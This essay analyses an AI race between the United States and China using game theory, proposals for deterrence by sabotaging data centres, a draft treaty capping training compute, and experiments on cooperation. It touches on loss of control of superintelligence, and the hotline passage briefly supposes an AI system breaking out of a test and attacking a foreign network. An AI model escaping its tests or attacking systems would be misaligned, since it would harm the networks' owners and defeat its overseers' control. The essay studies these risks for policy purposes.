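Deterrence works better when retaliation would do more damage. If an attack has a cost of 10 and an even chance of success, the prize has to be worth more than 120 to justify it when retaliation would do 100 of damage, and more than 1,020 when it would do 1,000. Retaliation doesn't deter countries from racing to AGI, because the loser can't strike back afterwards. A country that waits will be dominated if the leader succeeds, and will share in the disaster if the leader loses control. A worse disaster does little to make waiting more attractive, since waiting doesn't protect anyone from it.

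This reply explains why a state would join a race it thought was already under way. It is weaker when neither side has committed to racing, which is the situation Katzke and Futerman want governments to preserve. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

A rival may also understand enough about AI to spend heavily on competing without being sure enough to start a war, so Katzke and Futerman treat awareness too much as a matter of yes or no. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

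Their argument also has little force against the goals of the AI Action Plan, because they say a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. It applies more to Aschenbrenner, and to Amodei to the extent that he wants overwhelming military superiority.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Like Katzke and Futerman, they fear that a bid for superintelligence would provoke an attack, but they think governments could use the fear of such an attack to keep the peace.

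Hendrycks and his co-authors reason that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and that a state that lost control of one could destroy them. No promise of good behaviour would reassure the rivals, who would sabotage the project before it was finished. If every government expects this, none will attempt such a project. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could begin with secretly spoiling a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres.

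Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers threaten to punish an attack after it happens, while a government that threatens sabotage aims to stop a project before it succeeds, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this approach with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They think AI projects are vulnerable because data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of chips for months or years.

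Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as a temporary way to keep order and a route to inspections and enforceable limits, which governments have little reason to accept until they feel some pressure. In the meantime, each state has to be able to see what its rival is doing, recognise when the rival has gone too far, and stop it without starting a larger war. Critics have found problems with each of these requirements.

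#### Seeing the project and knowing when to act

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than supporters of deterrence admit. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show what the model inside has learned. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that developers might one day spread training across many sites or hide it underground.

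*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that this is circular, since a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. To get them, it would have to threaten something other than the suspected project, which looks more like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI and need no new reason to do so, and that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without their plan. They have a point, but it doesn't show that sabotage would make the race safer.

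Some supporters of deterrence would set the threshold for an attack at fully automated AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. MIRI considers this very late to intervene, because the first signs might appear shortly before a state gained a decisive advantage. Developers could also approach this threshold in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. A model built to write better software will usually be better at AI research too, and even its developers can't fully predict what it will be able to do.

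Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that a vague threat can still work. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattacks on critical infrastructure would lead to a nuclear response, and no rival has used one to bring down the power grid.

Amodei's account of Anthropic supports the critics. In January 2026 he wrote that the cycle of AI helping to build better AI had already started and was accelerating month by month. If so, a rival abroad would see automation increase gradually and would have to choose at what point to attack. Strategic ambiguity may deter a dramatic act like blacking out a country, but it's less likely to stop a company from automating a little more of its research each month.

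#### Stopping the project

Sabotage may only slow a project. A developer that finds damage to a training run can go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached, according to MIRI. AI hardware can be spread among several companies and differ from site to site, which would make it harder for one attack to disable all of it.

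MIRI also reports on role-playing exercises in which the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both kept making progress, but more slowly. Even unrestricted cyberattacks and physical strikes did not stop development in the games the essay's author had seen, though he warns that the sample was small.

Even a temporary delay can matter. If a country is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by eight, it falls behind. It then has its own reason to sabotage the new leader, and the two may hold each other back, as they did in the exercises. This would be a crude form of pacing that would leave both countries less secure.

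Critics at the research organisation RAND argue that the threat of sabotage gives a country no reason to stop its project. It loses the project whether it stops or is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten more than the project, perhaps other industries or military targets. MIRI argues that this would turn denial into punishment and make escalation more likely.

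Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined government might go ahead anyway. They expect the threat to make it divert money into protecting its data centres and steer away from the riskiest methods. If it refused every demand for inspection and negotiation, other countries would have clearer evidence of what it intended. Slowing a dangerous project is useful, and this claim is more plausible than the original idea that nobody would start one, but it is also weaker.

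#### Keeping the attack limited

Governments currently regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. An attack on an American data centre would be an attack on the United States, which has its own means of deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might rather risk American dominance than nuclear retaliation. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience rather than on threats of preventive war.

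Hendrycks and Khoja expect such attitudes to change as officials come to understand the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also think a series of small attacks could show how seriously a government took the matter before anyone fired a missile. This could work, but only if each government interpreted the other's first attacks correctly during a crisis.

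Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States rejects the whole arrangement, protects its AI projects, conceals their progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without agreed limits. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if this protection makes cyberattacks and covert sabotage ineffective, rivals will have only missiles left to threaten with, and the situation will become dangerously unstable. For this reason Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to leave their projects somewhat vulnerable, but a country that fears spies would find this hard to accept.

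Frelinger and Mueller (2026), researchers at RAND, suggest a more modest kind of deterrence in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to become more resilient, so that a rival's breakthrough would be less likely to leave it helpless. This would make second place less frightening, and the race models suggest that competitors take more care when they are less afraid of losing. But nobody knows how to prepare for a superintelligence that could defeat every existing defence. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, thinks such claims about military AI contain a lot of hype.

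### How large a lead, and what the rival does about it

Order through a leader requires a lead long enough to leave time for safety work and secure enough that theft would not erase it. It also requires a rival that negotiates when it sees it is losing, rather than attacking or taking greater risks to catch up. A rival is most likely to negotiate when the leader's ambitions seem limited. It could accept a country that sold most of the world's AI, but it might risk a war to stop one that was about to disable its nuclear weapons.

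Deterrence by sabotage works only if the rival sees the leader's advantage as dangerous while there is still time to destroy it. The rival may not react in time if AI improves too suddenly, but if AI improves slowly, the rival can copy or steal the leader's work and may never face a threat worth fighting over. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States and described progress up to 2025 as gradual enough to absorb. As long as that continues, neither country can easily dictate terms or has much reason to bomb the other's data centres.

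Delaney has roughly estimated how likely deterrence is to work if the United States is ahead. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together, Delaney's guesses imply about a 25 per cent chance that deterrence works as its supporters describe, and about a 17 per cent chance that China carries out the sabotage and the United States does not back down.

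## The case that agreement is within reach

The threat of sabotage is meant to deter governments from pursuing superintelligence by making the attempt likely to fail. People who think agreement is possible believe that the dangers of the technology could deter governments even without that threat. They argue that even a selfish government could prefer a pact to a race if winning the race is dangerous enough, so rivals wouldn't have to like each other or stop wanting an advantage.

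### When cheating stops paying

In the first payoff table for states A and B, racing alone was worth 70 and mutual restraint was worth 60. If a lone racer has a 0.5 chance of avoiding catastrophe instead of 0.7, racing alone is worth 50, and the state that holds back gets 10 instead of 14. The other payoffs stay the same.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 60, B 60 | A 10, B 50 |
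| **A races** | A 50, B 10 | A 30, B 30 |

If A trusts B to hold back, A gets 60 by also holding back and only 50 by racing. At a survival chance of 0.6, racing alone is also worth 60. The two states are in a prisoner's dilemma above 0.6 and an assurance game below it. Katzke and Futerman think the real rivals are in an assurance game.

This game is also called the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. An essay in Fortune (2026) applies the story to the United States and China. In the essay, the stag stands for both the gains from trade and preventing mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other.

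Mutual racing is also stable. If B races, A gets 30 by racing and only 10 by holding back, so A has to be at least two-thirds sure that B will hold back before it does the same. Two governments that both want restraint could race for years because each expects the other to race.

Still, a treaty has to achieve less in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma. It mainly has to convince each side that the other will comply, rather than make cheating unprofitable. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game. Rivals can make cooperation more likely by trusting each other more, or by changing the payoffs so that they need less trust.

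Goodwill matters less than shared beliefs about the danger. Suppose government A thinks that a government racing alone has a 0.5 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while government B thinks the chance is 0.7. B will race whatever A does. A knows this, so it races too, despite its greater caution. Both also race if B privately agrees with A but A doesn't know it. If both believe the lower figure, and each knows that the other believes it, B can hold back purely for its own safety. Evidence that convinces both governments might therefore help more than a friendly summit.

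More alarming evidence would also reduce how much the two sides need to trust each other. If both thought the world had a 30 per cent chance of surviving if one side raced alone and a 20 per cent chance if both raced, each would need to be only 17 per cent sure that the other wouldn't race.

### How much danger the argument needs

In this table, restraint is stable only if a lone racer's risk of catastrophe exceeds 40 per cent. Most published estimates of the danger from AI are lower. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts put the chance of human extinction at around 10 per cent. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed humans at every task. These estimates are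 for AI in general, and a hurried project would presumably be more dangerous. But if the risk to a lone racer were 10 per cent, racing alone would be worth 90, and the prisoner's dilemma would return.

Scher and his co-authors, who work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe should be enough to make governments act. The table supports this if a catastrophe scores below −300, on a scale where winning scores 100 and losing 20, because a 10 per cent risk then makes racing alone worth less than 60. Many people would score human extinction that low, but a government that fears foreign domination almost as much as extinction would not.

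The optimists' case therefore depends on what governments believe and value, which is hard to establish from outside. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven on the paper by Roussel and colleagues, leaves open whether the conditions for a self-interested moratorium hold today. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. The competitors are plainly racing, which shows that they think it benefits them, but they may be wrong.

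Root (2026) reaches a more pessimistic result for the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, yet both countries end up sabotaging each other. This outcome follows from the payoffs he assumes, which the optimists dispute.

### Small steps and conditional promises

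Many proposals begin with cooperation that requires rivals to give up little. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues from a 2018 workshop, recommended early work on concrete, low-stakes issues to set precedents for later. It also recommended building a community of experts and decision-makers who trust one another and can coordinate quickly in an emergency.

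A hotline for AI incidents is one such step, and Scher and colleagues include it among the measures governments could adopt now. If an American AI system broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese network, officials could use the hotline to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Later, each could give the other a confidential annual report on its most consequential systems and advance notice of major training runs, without handing over the models or their algorithms.

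Shared testing could bring the two sides' beliefs about danger closer together. Scher and his co-authors propose that the United States and China agree on how to test openly released models for risks such as help with biological weapons. Companies could also publish comparable measures of progress. In November 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, OpenAI released figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next in a text, so lower is better. OpenAI asked other developers to release their figures and proposed using them for pacing AI development. The figures would be comparable only if all developers measured perplexity on the same text.

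None of this would slow anyone down, but it could give each side more reason to trust the other. *Against racing to AGI* argues that cooperation with limited, agreed forms of verification and enforcement is unlikely to raise the risk of military escalation and might lower it, which is an advantage over deterrence by sabotage.

In a conditional commitment, a company or government promises to slow down if named rivals do the same. Suppose B promises to hold back for as long as A does, and can see what A is doing. A then chooses between mutual restraint, worth 60, and a mutual race, worth 30. A no longer risks holding back alone, which would be worth only 10.

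If B promises to stop racing provided A does too, and A believes it, A gets 60 by stopping and 30 by racing in both tables. In the original table, however, racing alone is worth 70, so B would gain by breaking its promise once A had stopped, and A would expect it to. When racing alone is worth only 50, as in an assurance game, B would lose by breaking its promise. Conditional promises are therefore much more believable in an assurance game, although both sides still need a way to check compliance.

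Two parties that each say "we will if they will" can wait for each other forever. They need a date or an event at which both stop. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for frontier developers, uses tests for dangerous capabilities as the trigger. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". That is easy to agree with because "sufficiently" leaves the threshold open. Developers would have to settle which test results require a pause before any of them had a model that failed the tests and a reason to protect it.

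Some American politicians want AI companies to start coordinating without waiting for a treaty. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged frontier developers to work together on the pace of development. They thought this was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. However, competition law generally stops rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products, so the developers may need a government's permission. They would also need their Chinese competitors to join, or at least not to overtake them.

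### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They say society may need the option of gaining more time, but competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole.

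They therefore ask the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI development once AI systems are doing that development. They don't ask anyone to slow down now, propose a speed limit, or say what should trigger one. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, also describes them as asking for help building tools in case a slowdown becomes necessary.

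Preparing in advance makes sense if the need could arise suddenly, because governments can't train inspectors or negotiate rules in the few weeks after an alarming test result. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, one of the signatories, wanted to start with more openness within the United States about frontier training and companies' internal use of new models. He also wanted governments to build the capacity for international coordination that each side could verify, even if they never used it.

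The request also appealed to people who disagreed about what should come next. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who signed opposed stopping altogether. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile because it brought in more signatures.

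But this makes the letter weaker evidence for an assurance game, which requires rivals to share a belief about how dangerous racing is. The signatories agree on the more modest claim that governments should prepare. Most of them work for American companies, so the letter also provides little evidence of what Chinese developers think.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma, because a company that slows down alone could lose. That is also true in an assurance game. In both games, competitors prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race and may sincerely ask for help in achieving it. The games differ in whether a company would keep its promise if it were sure the others were keeping theirs, and signing a letter can't show that.

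### A treaty to stop the largest training runs

The strictest proposals would ban the most powerful AI for as long as it remained unsafe. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, borrowed principles from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and his co-authors published a much more detailed draft in November 2025. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI.

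The draft sets these limits on the compute for a new model:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Up to 10²² FLOP** | No approval needed |
| **10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP** | Only with approval and monitoring by inspectors |
| **Above 10²⁴ FLOP** | Banned, apart from approved exceptions |

Twenty thousand chips running at 40 per cent of full speed, as in the earlier example of a frontier training run, would reach the limit in about a day and a half. The limit is low enough to rule out some existing models, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Further training of models that predate the treaty would be limited to 10²³ FLOP, because nobody can recall models that have already been available for anyone to download.

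Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would move these clusters into declared facilities, register the location, type and number of the chips, and update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely for permitted work. Small clusters could stay outside the system because even 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

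Limits on compute would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what now takes about 240 times as much. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI and into faster AI chips, but it allows work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis.

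#### Countries that stay outside

One objection is that countries outside the treaty would carry on. Scher and his co-authors estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Their answer is that coalition members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make them, but would normally allow chip sales to one another. Joining would therefore be the easiest way for most countries to obtain chips. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, unless the coalition stopped that too.

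This could work well against a country that depends on imported chips. It could not hold back China, which already makes some of its own, so China has to be a founding member of the coalition. It also would not remove chips that a non-member had already bought. In these cases the coalition would use diplomacy and sanctions and then, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on AI facilities.

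#### Enforcement against the founders

The same penalties would apply to members. A member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could take "protective actions" against it, from cyberattacks to seizing or destroying chips. The member would have to give its reasons publicly, stop when the threat was over and refrain from regime change or annexation. The other members would promise in advance not to retaliate.

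This makes deterrence by sabotage part of a treaty and removes one of its weaknesses, because a breach of a 10²⁴ FLOP limit is much easier to recognise than the moment when AI research becomes fully automated. But the United States or China might break a promise not to retaliate if one of its data centres were actually struck.

The two founders would also be hard to punish by any other means. They would be the first members of an executive council that makes decisions by consensus, including whether to approve a surprise inspection. China and the United States could therefore each block an inspection on their own soil, and probably also a finding that they had broken the treaty. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country gather its own intelligence and act on it. Enforcement between the two most important members would still depend largely on what each could do to the other.

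A country could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. This requirement is meant to solve the commitment problem, since a country that left to build superintelligence would begin without the hardware. A small country might comply, but it would be hard to make a superpower do so. Scher and his co-authors suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or keep important facilities in other countries. Both ideas would require a great deal of trust, and these governments need a treaty because they trust each other so little.

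Scher and his co-authors accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. They see hotlines, disclosures and tests of inspection methods as steps toward one. They admit that the United States would give up its lead and that everyone would lose some benefits of better AI.

### Would enforcement require a world government?

Hawking feared that a world government strong enough to control dangerous technology might become a tyranny. In his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom argued that if some future invention made mass destruction easy, civilisation might survive only with far more extensive policing and stronger global governance, which would bring serious dangers of their own.

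Supporters of a treaty reply that an authority over one technology need not govern anything else. Under the draft, the coalition could inspect a data centre and stop a training run, but it would have no power over a member's taxes, courts or elections. Few private individuals own enough chips to come under its rules. Existing AI services could continue. The coalition's technical body could also exempt projects such as self-driving cars, unless a member of the executive council vetoed the exemption.

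Such a system could still be oppressive. Officials would keep track of where AI researchers worked, interview some of them and punish forbidden research. Other countries could suggest amendments, but only the executive council could adopt them, so at first two governments would make the rules for everyone else. Each could veto the other, which would give some protection against domination by one but little against rules that suit both.

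Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, but they think the current course is more dangerous. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unprecedented power. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a controllable superintelligence soon, but it won't persuade someone who thinks superintelligence is far off, because that person would have to accept decades of surveillance to prevent something that might not happen.

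The system would also stay narrow only if the ban on research worked. If the compute needed for a given level of ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, the coalition would have to monitor ever smaller clusters to maintain the same control. A limit of 16 chips would shrink to less than one within three years. Scher and his co-authors warn that ordinary home computers could eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

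## Does human psychology rule out restraint?

Hawking's remark that evolution hard-wired aggression into human genes might suggest that people can't keep a pact with their rivals. This worry combines three claims: that people inherit aggression, that they misjudge their rivals, and that the ambitious individuals who run AI companies will never give way to one another. Any of these could be true without the others, and they call for different remedies. A hotline, for example, might correct a misjudgement but wouldn't make people less aggressive.

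### Inherited aggression

If inherited aggression made cooperation impossible, changing the rules of a game would make little difference to how people played it. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) divided 112 students into groups of four and changed the rules of the game they played. In each of ten rounds, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. The project paid each member 0.4 tokens for every token in it. If all four gave everything, each ended the round with 32 tokens, but a student who kept everything while the other three gave everything would have had 44. As in a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player did best by giving nothing, whatever the others did.

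Each student also played ten rounds in which members could punish one another after seeing what everyone had given. A punishment point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. It also cost the punisher, from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. Some groups stayed together for all ten rounds, while others changed members every round. These were the average contributions in the last round, out of 20 tokens:

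| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Same group throughout** | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| **New group each round** | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the groups that stayed together, 53 per cent of students gave nothing in the last round without punishment. With punishment, 82.5 per cent of the same students gave everything. Contributions rose as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment and fell as soon as they withdrew it, although the students' genes stayed the same.

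Anger seems to have driven much of the punishment. In the fixed groups, students who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average and lost about two-thirds of their earnings for the round. A selfish player would not have paid to punish anyone, least of all in the last round, when punishment could no longer change anyone's behaviour. Punishment supported cooperation in this experiment, even though hurting someone at one's own expense looks a lot like the aggression Hawking feared.

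The conditions in the experiment were favourable. Nobody could lose more than a round's earnings, and the students never learned who had punished them, so they couldn't take revenge on that person. A government that punishes another can rarely stay anonymous, and its target may hit back.

The decline in cooperation without punishment can also be explained without an aggressive instinct. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) traces it to people who are willing to contribute if others do, but want to contribute slightly less than them. Suppose everyone starts by giving 10 tokens and then gives four-fifths of the previous round's average. By the tenth round they are giving 1.3, even though nobody wants to exploit the group.

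### Fear of a shared disaster

The Zurich students were trying to gain something together, whereas the main purpose of a pact on AI would be to prevent a disaster. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested whether fear of a common loss would make people contribute. They gave each member of a six-person group €40. The group had to collect €120, half its money, over ten rounds. If it fell short, the members risked losing everything they had kept.

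When the risk of that loss was 90 per cent, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50 per cent only one of ten did, and at 10 per cent none did. A player who contributed a fair share to a successful group kept €20 for certain. A player who gave nothing to a group that failed would keep an average of €4 at 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. The groups that failed at 10 per cent may have made a sensible bet. The failures at 90 per cent are more troubling, because every member of those groups would have been better off if the group had succeeded.

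A 10 per cent risk of human extinction would be far worse than a 10 per cent risk of losing some pocket money, so the low success rate doesn't apply directly to AI. Those players also had no rival to beat. People who do have one may respond more to the rival than to the danger. The 172 pairs of players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* seemed to do this. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development nearly doubled after the opponent had chosen it, while these players' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices.

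This suggests that a player's temperament mattered less than the other player's last move, though the analysis was exploratory. The evidence on falling behind was less consistent, because the effect of a player's position depended on whether their own last move had been safe or unsafe.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The players in the 2008 experiment knew how much they had to contribute, but nobody knows which AI model, or what level of ability, would be too dangerous to build. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), an experiment by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, tested how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation. When groups knew the threshold for avoiding a disaster, most reached it. Uncertainty about how much damage the disaster would do made little difference, but uncertainty about the threshold caused cooperation to collapse.

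In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg then varied how much the players knew about the threshold. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the design. Each person in a group of ten could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15.

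With a known threshold of 150, a player could buy a fair share of 15 chips for €6 and avoid losing €15. If the threshold could instead be anywhere between 100 and 200, the cheap chips only take the group to 100. Each chip after that lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer gains €0.20 from a chip that costs €1. The ten players together gain €2 from it, so the group would be better off with the chip, but no selfish member has a reason to buy it.

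A narrower range makes each chip count for more. The middle column below applies the same calculation to the other ranges, once a group's total has reached the range:

| Threshold | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **Exactly 150** | €15.05 for the 150th chip | 80% |
| **145 to 155** | €1.55 | 40% |
| **140 to 160** | €0.80 | 0% |
| **135 to 165** | €0.55 | 0% |
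| **100 to 200** | €0.20 | 0% |

Groups succeeded only when the chip was worth more to its buyer than it cost.

An AI developer deciding whether to delay its next model is in much the same position as a player facing the widest range. If the dangerous level could lie anywhere in the next several generations of models, holding back one of them removes only a small part of the risk, while the developer bears all the losses from the delay. It could therefore accept that the danger is real and still go ahead. Shared alarm may not be enough to turn the race into an assurance game, because rivals may also have to agree roughly where the danger begins.

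Hurlstone and his co-authors tested whether a warning could come in time to help, using a version of the 2008 game with 240 people. A group that missed the target lost 90 per cent of its remaining money. When groups knew the target was $120, nine out of ten reached it. When the target could be anything from $0 to $240, only three out of ten raised $120, the average target. Other groups began with the same uncertainty but received a warning halfway through. Seven out of ten raised $120 when the warning narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, compared with four out of ten when it narrowed the range to between $84 and $156.

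The more precise warning may have helped, but with ten groups in each condition, the difference between seven successes and three could be chance. Only two of the seven successful groups gave the $132 that would have made them completely safe. For a similar warning to work for AI, every developer would have to know how close it was to the danger point, to within about 10 per cent, and no existing test of AI models can measure that.

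A treaty could replace the unknown danger point with an agreed limit, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft. But a training run slightly above the limit would not set off a disaster by itself, so fear of disaster alone would not keep developers below it. The treaty would need penalties, and the Zurich experiment gives some reason to think people will impose them even when doing so leaves them worse off.

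### From students to governments

These experiments show that people can cooperate under some rules and fail under others, but not how often governments would succeed. The Zurich students earned an average of $34 for about two hours, and no one's career or country was at stake. The players could also see after each round how much the group had contributed, and often how much each member had, while rival governments would need inspectors or spies to get similar information about each other.

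The games also make cooperation easier than a race does. A player who kept all the money gained no power over the rest. A generous player could make up for a stingy one by contributing more, but a company can't cancel out a rival's training run by pausing its own for longer.

Governments also differ from students because their leaders act for others. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), groups elected people to play the collective-risk game for them. Voters tended to choose selfish representatives, who held back their own contributions and got fairer players to cover the shortfall. That may work when there are enough fair players, but if the United States and China both sent such representatives, neither would be likely to cover the shortfall.

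Talking can help people cooperate. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups, including culturally mixed ones, did better when members could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Messages kept willing players contributing when the group fell behind, but had no effect on committed free riders.

### How states misread each other

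Even governments that want restraint may fail to see that their rivals want it too. Jervis gave several reasons in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. Officials tend to see a rival as more united and calculating than it is, so they may mistake an accident or a quarrel between its departments for part of a plan. They also know their own intentions are peaceful and assume the rival knows it too. When the rival arms itself, they conclude that it must be hostile because they can't imagine that it is afraid of them, and the rival may be making the same mistake about them.

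The documents on Able Archer 83 give an unusually clear example. In this November 1983 exercise, NATO rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise Western attack since 1981, and during the exercise Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. In May 1984 American intelligence analysts concluded that Soviet leaders did not really fear imminent war.

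In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the episode and found that the analysts had been too confident. In its report, which the US government declassified in 2015, the board wrote that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war, but some Soviet officials did mistake a military exercise for possible preparations to attack, and American analysts wrongly thought the Soviets were only pretending to be afraid.

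President Ronald Reagan later wrote that he was surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States. In 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. Misperception had made the preceding years more dangerous, but it did not prevent an agreement.

Jervis thought that hostility was sometimes real. In the 1930s, British leaders underestimated how far Hitler wanted to go, so assuming the best of a rival can also lead to error. The tendency to see a rival's actions as a single plan could be particularly misleading with AI. A Chinese company might release a powerful model to win customers, and officials in Washington might take it for a move by the Chinese state. Better information could correct that mistake, but only if officials trusted the source.

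### Founders who would not leave it to each other

The founders of three of the American frontier developers knew one another well and often agreed about the danger, but they started their companies because they did not trust someone else to build powerful AI. The best evidence of this motive at OpenAI comes from emails made public in Musk's lawsuit against the company. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The following year Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress".

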